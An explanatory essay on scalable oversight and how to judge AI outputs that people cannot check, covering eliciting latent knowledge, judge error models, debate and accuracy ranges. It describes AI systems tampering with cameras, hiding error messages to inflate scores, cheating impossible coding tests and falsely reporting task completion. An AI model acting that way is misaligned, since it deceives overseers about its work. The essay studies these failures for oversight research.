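A k of 0 is a different problem from an unknown k. Suppose judges approve 70% of outputs and the developer has no gold labels. The share of correct outputs could be 70% if judges check everything, 60% if k is 0.5 and a is 0.8, or any value if k is 0 and a is 0.7. If k is unknown but above 0, the judgments may still contain plenty of information, and an expert who checked 200 outputs could show the developer how to use it. If k is 0, the expert's labels are still useful, but the ordinary judgments add nothing to them. The problem is hardest when experts can't check the outputs either, because then nobody can supply gold labels or measure k.

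### Two explanations of the same labels

Even when no person can check an output, the AI system that produced it may have information about whether it is correct. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how a developer could train a system to report such information honestly.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible plan, then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the resulting videos would look fine too. The system's prediction model must somehow represent the tampering to predict those videos correctly. The developer therefore trains an extra component, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the prediction model's internal calculations.

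Training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" converts what the prediction model has worked out into an answer. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video, and gives that as its answer. The argument that labels can't separate them has five steps:

1. The training labels record what people believe after seeing the plan and the video.
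2. The developer uses only cases that are simple enough for people to judge correctly.
3. In those cases, people's beliefs match the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and fit the labels equally well.
4. The labels therefore can't determine which reporter the training produces, however many the developer collects.
5. The reporters disagree about plans that fool people, which are the cases where the developer most needs an honest answer.

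If people mislabel any cases, the wrong reporter, the human simulator, can fit the labels better than the direct translator. For example, if people mislabel 10 of 10,000 cases, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, but the direct translator matches only 9,990.

Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to collect correct labels for harder cases. A person who plans the tampering can label the result correctly even if it fools an observer. AI assistants could teach people enough to understand more of the plans. People could also adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos. Each method rules out a reporter that simulates an unaided observer. A reporter that simulates the best-informed person could still match every label, but it would be wrong about tampering that relies on facts no person understands. The third method might also leave people with a model of the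 world that has no concept of a diamond.

This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method once they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, without estimating how likely that situation is. They also think a reporter trained on easy questions might well answer hard ones honestly, though labels on easy questions can't confirm this. Their reason is that translation may be the most natural way to use what the prediction model has already computed.

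*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of the argument. In its example, an AI system answers questions about the weather using a station's measurements of temperature, rain and wind. The developers can reward correct answers about those measurements, but not about sunshine, which nobody recorded. The theorem states that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training might still produce honest systems most of the time, and the theorem does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal calculations.

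### Preferences have the same problem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a similar ambiguity in what people want. Their model describes a person by a reward function, which scores the options, and a planner, which turns those scores into actions and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function can explain any behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. For example, someone who always takes the stairs may like stairs and choose well, hate stairs and always choose the worst option, or have no preference and take the stairs out of habit.

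Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that explanations like habit are simpler than a realistic account of someone's tastes and biases. An account in which the person has the opposite preferences and consistently acts against them is also about as simple as the realistic one. The argument is partly informal, because the length of an explanation depends on the language used to express it.

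Yes-or-no judgments have the same kind of mirror image. If 60% of outputs are correct, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.4, judges approve 70% of outputs. They would also approve 70% if 40% were correct, with s = 0.4 and f = 0.9, which describes judges who approve incorrect outputs more often than correct ones. Adding judges doesn't help, because swapping "correct" and "incorrect" throughout the model doesn't change the probability of any pattern of verdicts. The Dawid-Skene method avoids this problem by assuming that judges do better than chance.

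Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative", because we can't infer them from observed behaviour. People seem to share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. It is usually safe to assume that judges do better than chance on easy outputs, but less safe when training has made wrong outputs persuasive.

Other assumptions could favour the direct translator over the human simulator. A developer might expect honest answers to vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the evidence looks the same to a person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a training method that rewards reporters for more variable answers. The method fails if the reporter uses the prediction model's internal state as a source of random numbers. The reporter can then pick at random among the situations a person would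 consider possible, so its answers vary without becoming more honest.

A developer could also assume a specific model of how judges make mistakes. The model would have to describe what judges see and what they conclude from it.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study judges who reason consistently but don't see everything an AI system does. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and people judge its work from a log. The agent can use a command that hides error messages, so a log with no message about the installation could mean either that the agent skipped the installation or that it tried, failed and hid the errors.

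Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failed one −10 and a skipped one 0. A failure with hidden errors is worth −12, because it is harder to fix. Installation succeeds 40% of the time. Judges who see an empty log and think there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure value the outcome at 0.2 × (−12) = −2.4. An agent that hides errors then gets an average score of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−2.4), or about 2.6.

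| What the agent does | True average value | Average score from judges with 20% suspicion | Average score from judges with 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −2.4 | −10.8 |
| Installs and shows errors | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Installs and hides errors | −3.2 | 2.6 | −2.5 |

Skipping is the best choice, but neither group of judges would teach the agent to skip. The trusting judges give the highest score for hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy gets a higher score by making people overestimate it more. The suspicious judges give the highest score for installing and showing errors, which is worth 2 less than skipping. They call this overjustification, because the policy gives up real value so that people don't underestimate it.

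Lang and colleagues prove that if training on such judgments produces a policy that isn't truly the best, and no truly best policy would have received the top score, then at least one of these problems must occur. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the judges see, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that the developer treats the judges as if they saw everything.

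### When knowing the judges' beliefs helps

Suppose the developer knows that the judges have 20% suspicion. Let h be the value of a hidden failure and m the value of a skipped installation. Judgments of empty logs give only one equation:

0.2h + 0.8m = −2.4

The true values, h = −12 and m = 0, satisfy it, but so do h = 0 and m = −3, which would make hiding errors the best policy. So the developer can't tell which policy the judges would want, even knowing exactly what they believe.

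A second group of judges with the same values and a known suspicion of 90% would give another equation, 0.9h + 0.1m = −10.8. The two equations have only one solution, h = −12 and m = 0. The developer can therefore use differences in what judges believe to work out what they value.

The two groups' beliefs must differ enough. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, but how small depends on the setting. If the second group's suspicion is really 90% and the developer assumes 85%, the inferred gap between skipping and a hidden failure is 12.9 instead of 12. If the suspicion is really 25% and the developer assumes 30%, an error of the same size halves the inferred gap to 6, because the two groups' beliefs hardly differ.

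The paper tested this kind of correction with simulated judges whose beliefs were known exactly. In four small installation problems, ordinary training never found the best policy, but training that accounted for the judges' beliefs found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the judgments in that problem weren't enough to fully identify the judges' values.

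*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the idea to features of an output. It assumes that a judgment adds up the values of the features the judge believes are present. One of its examples concerns security vulnerabilities in code. Suppose working code is worth 3 to a judge and a vulnerability is worth −5. If a program works but has a vulnerability that the judge misses, the judge gives it 3. If the judge never notices a vulnerability in any program, the scores contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a reward function that favours them would fit the scores equally well.

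Adding one program in which the judge does notice a vulnerability solves the problem. The judge scores that program 3 − 5 = −2, and the difference between the two scores shows that a vulnerability is worth −5. The developer can then correct the first program's score from 3 to −2. In general, the judgments determine the values if every possible output's list of features is a weighted sum of lists of features the judge believed were present. Judges can therefore miss many problems, as long as they sometimes recognise each kind.

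The developer also has to know that the first program contains a vulnerability. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a capable AI model to stand for what an output contains. A second version of the model, prompted to think like a human evaluator or saved from earlier in training, would stand for what judges notice. Lang and Forré haven't tested this.

Belief models are most useful when judges know what they want but misperceive what happened. They add little when the judge's values are obvious but nobody knows the relevant fact. For example, everyone who judges a proof wants a correct one, but a belief model can't establish whether the proof is correct.

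### From easy cases to hard ones

A developer might measure judges' error rates on outputs that people can check and apply the same rates to the rest. Suppose judges approve 90% of correct easy outputs (s = 0.9) and 40% of incorrect ones (f = 0.4). On hard outputs, they can tell whether the answer is correct only 10% of the time (k = 0.1), and otherwise approve 80% of the time (a = 0.8). If 30% of the hard outputs are correct, judges approve 75% of them, and the corrected estimate of the share that is correct is 70%. If 90% are correct, judges approve 81%, and the estimate is 82%. The estimate therefore rises by only 12 percentage points when the true share rises by 60.

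The developer could measure how the gap between s and f shrinks as tasks get harder, but would still have to guess how the trend continues. If the gap is 0.4 on easy tasks and 0.2 on medium ones, it may halve again to 0.1 on hard ones or fall by another 0.2 to zero.

Another approach is to train a capable AI system on easy or imperfect labels and hope that it learns the task instead of the labellers' mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this with a weak model in place of human judges, training GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. With an extra training term that encouraged confident predictions, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The approach worked less well for reward models.

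The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered. Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% if trained on correct labels. If the strong model scores 72% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap. Computing that figure requires correct answers, which the developer lacks for the hardest tasks. An AI system may also imitate people's mistakes more easily than GPT-2's, because it has learned from so much human writing.

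*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this approach for AI agents that do safety research. A developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will then be good at designing new ones. The easier task of predicting results can teach the agent only what the existing tests measure, so the training may not help if those tests measure honesty poorly. To confirm that the skill has carried over, the developer needs either a way to judge the harder task of designing tests or a theory that reliably predicts how training generalises.

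Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems' success at writing doesn't show that skills carry over from tasks with checkable answers, because people can judge writing fairly well and developers probably train on those judgments directly. They also cite evidence that behaviour gets worse on harder tasks. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, so these rates don't apply to ordinary hard work, but they show why a developer can't assume that a system that behaves well on tasks it can solve will behave equally well on the rest.

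Developers can test part of the assumption on tasks that experts can judge but ordinary judges can't, or on completed research whose results are known but that the AI system hasn't seen. Bowkis and colleagues recommend both. If a method works on these tasks, developers have more reason to trust it on slightly harder ones, but it remains untested on tasks too hard for the experts.

### Making more outputs checkable

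Raising k avoids some of these assumptions. An AI critique does this by pointing to a possible error, which a judge may be able to confirm even if they couldn't have found it themselves. Critiques therefore mainly raise k₀, the chance that a judge recognises an incorrect output as incorrect. Suppose judges can verify 10% of outputs of either kind and approve 80% of the rest, so that s is 0.82 and f is 0.72. If critiques raise k₀ to 0.5, f falls to 0.4 and the gap between s and f grows from 0.10 to 0.42. But if critiques also lead judges to reject a fifth of the correct outputs they would have approved, s falls to 0.66 and the gap is 0.26.

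A judge can also reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides datasets for detecting this, with long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Experts marked the solutions as correct or identified their errors. An AI model being tested must decide whether a solution is flawed and describe any error. One dataset includes arguments with the correct conclusion that a program is wrong but an incorrect account of the fault. The models tested varied in how well they found errors, so researchers could use the weaker ones in place of human judges in oversight experiments.

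Asking judges to name the error gives a more direct measure of k₀. Suppose judges reject 60 of 100 flawed solutions but identify the real error in only 25. If judges can name every error they find and never name one correctly by luck, k₀ is 0.25. The other 35 rejections were guesses, and judges guessing this way would also reject correct solutions.

Results on whether assistance helps people are mixed. An AI assistant's evidence helped the raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* when the assistant was right, but AI-written lists of points to investigate didn't help in the confirmation bias experiments.

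In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks a winner. This can show which side's claims hold up when challenged on points the judge can check. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges in experiments from 2023 and 2024 were more accurate with a debate than with a single AI system randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. That is a fairly weak comparison, because the single system argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Judges also did better when the debaters were more capable. Recchia and colleagues warn that this improvement may stop on harder problems if the debaters rely on reasoning they can't fully explain.

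Bowkis and colleagues add that debate and similar methods break a hard question into smaller ones, some of which may still be too hard to judge. The answers can also depend on each other. Suppose ten tests each have a 50% chance of missing a serious fault. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. If there is a 10% chance that they share a false assumption that makes them all miss the fault, the chance that all ten miss it rises to about 1 in 10. Judging each test correctly doesn't reveal this risk unless someone also asks what the tests have in common.

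Developers can plant errors to measure how often reviewers find them. Suppose reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors and 12 natural errors, meaning ones that were already there. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, there were about 12/0.6 = 20 natural errors, and 8 remain. If they find only a fifth of the natural errors, there were 60, and 48 remain. Training tends to leave the mistakes that judges miss, so natural errors may well be harder to find than planted ones. They may also be kinds that nobody thinks to plant. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

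Sometimes a developer can wait to see whether a forecast comes true or a repaired program keeps working. These outcomes may matter more than any judge's opinion, but a sound decision can turn out badly through bad luck. Outcomes show how many approved plans failed, but not how many rejected plans would have succeeded. The policy may also have changed by the time results arrive. Waiting is not acceptable for the most dangerous failures, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on deployment to reveal its mistakes.

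For mathematics and some software, a computer can check a formal proof step by step. This brings k close to 1 for the question of whether the conclusion follows from the axioms. Bowkis and colleagues list convincing but false proofs among the errors that AI systems make, and a proof checker would reject them. The checker doesn't test whether the formal statement expresses what the developer wanted. For example, if a developer wants a program that sorts lists, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. People therefore still have to judge the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof. Many outputs, such as medical advice or research plans, have no adequate formal statement.

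### Reporting a range instead of one figure

If nobody can check some of the outputs, a developer can report the range of accuracy rates consistent with the evidence. Suppose experts check 700 of 1,000 outputs and find 560 correct, and nobody can check the other 300. The share of correct outputs is then between 56%, if all 300 are wrong, and 86%, if all 300 are right. Choi and colleagues call these limits identification bounds. They reflect uncertainty about the unchecked outputs, whereas a confidence interval reflects random error from checking a sample. More judgments from people who can't verify the 300 outputs won't narrow the range.

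A range can include uncertainty from both sampling and the outputs nobody can check. If experts check a random 200 of the 700 checkable outputs and find 160 correct, the 95% confidence interval for the share correct among the 700 is about 75% to 85%. The other 300 could be anywhere from all wrong to all correct, so the range for the full 1,000 is 53% to 89%.

A developer can narrow the range by making assumptions. Suppose again that experts have checked all 700 outputs they could check, and that ordinary judges approved 78% of the 300 that experts couldn't.

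| Assumption about the 300 unchecked outputs | Share of all 1,000 that are correct |
|---|---|
| None | 56% to 86% |
| They are correct no more often than the checked outputs | 56% to 80% |
| s is between 0.80 and 0.95, and f is between 0.40 and 0.70 | 66% to 85% |
| Both of the above | 66% to 80% |
| s is exactly 0.9 and f is exactly 0.4, as on easier outputs | 79% |

The last row looks the most precise only because it relies on the strongest assumption. Listing the assumptions lets readers reject the ones they don't believe. Even the widest range can settle some decisions. A developer can proceed if they need at least half of the outputs to be correct, but not if they need 90%. But if another system's range is 60% to 82%, these data don't show which system is better.

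Ranges can also guide training. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for methods that act cautiously when several sets of values fit the judgments. In the installation example with 20% suspicion, suppose the developer knows only that every outcome is worth between −15 and 10. Among the values that fit the judgments, skipping could be worth as little as −5.5, and installing with hidden errors could average as little as −5. Installing and showing errors averages −2 in every case. A developer who wants the best worst case would therefore train the agent to show its errors. Showing errors is worth 2 less than skipping, which is in fact the best choice, but the agent no longer gains anything by hiding its failures.
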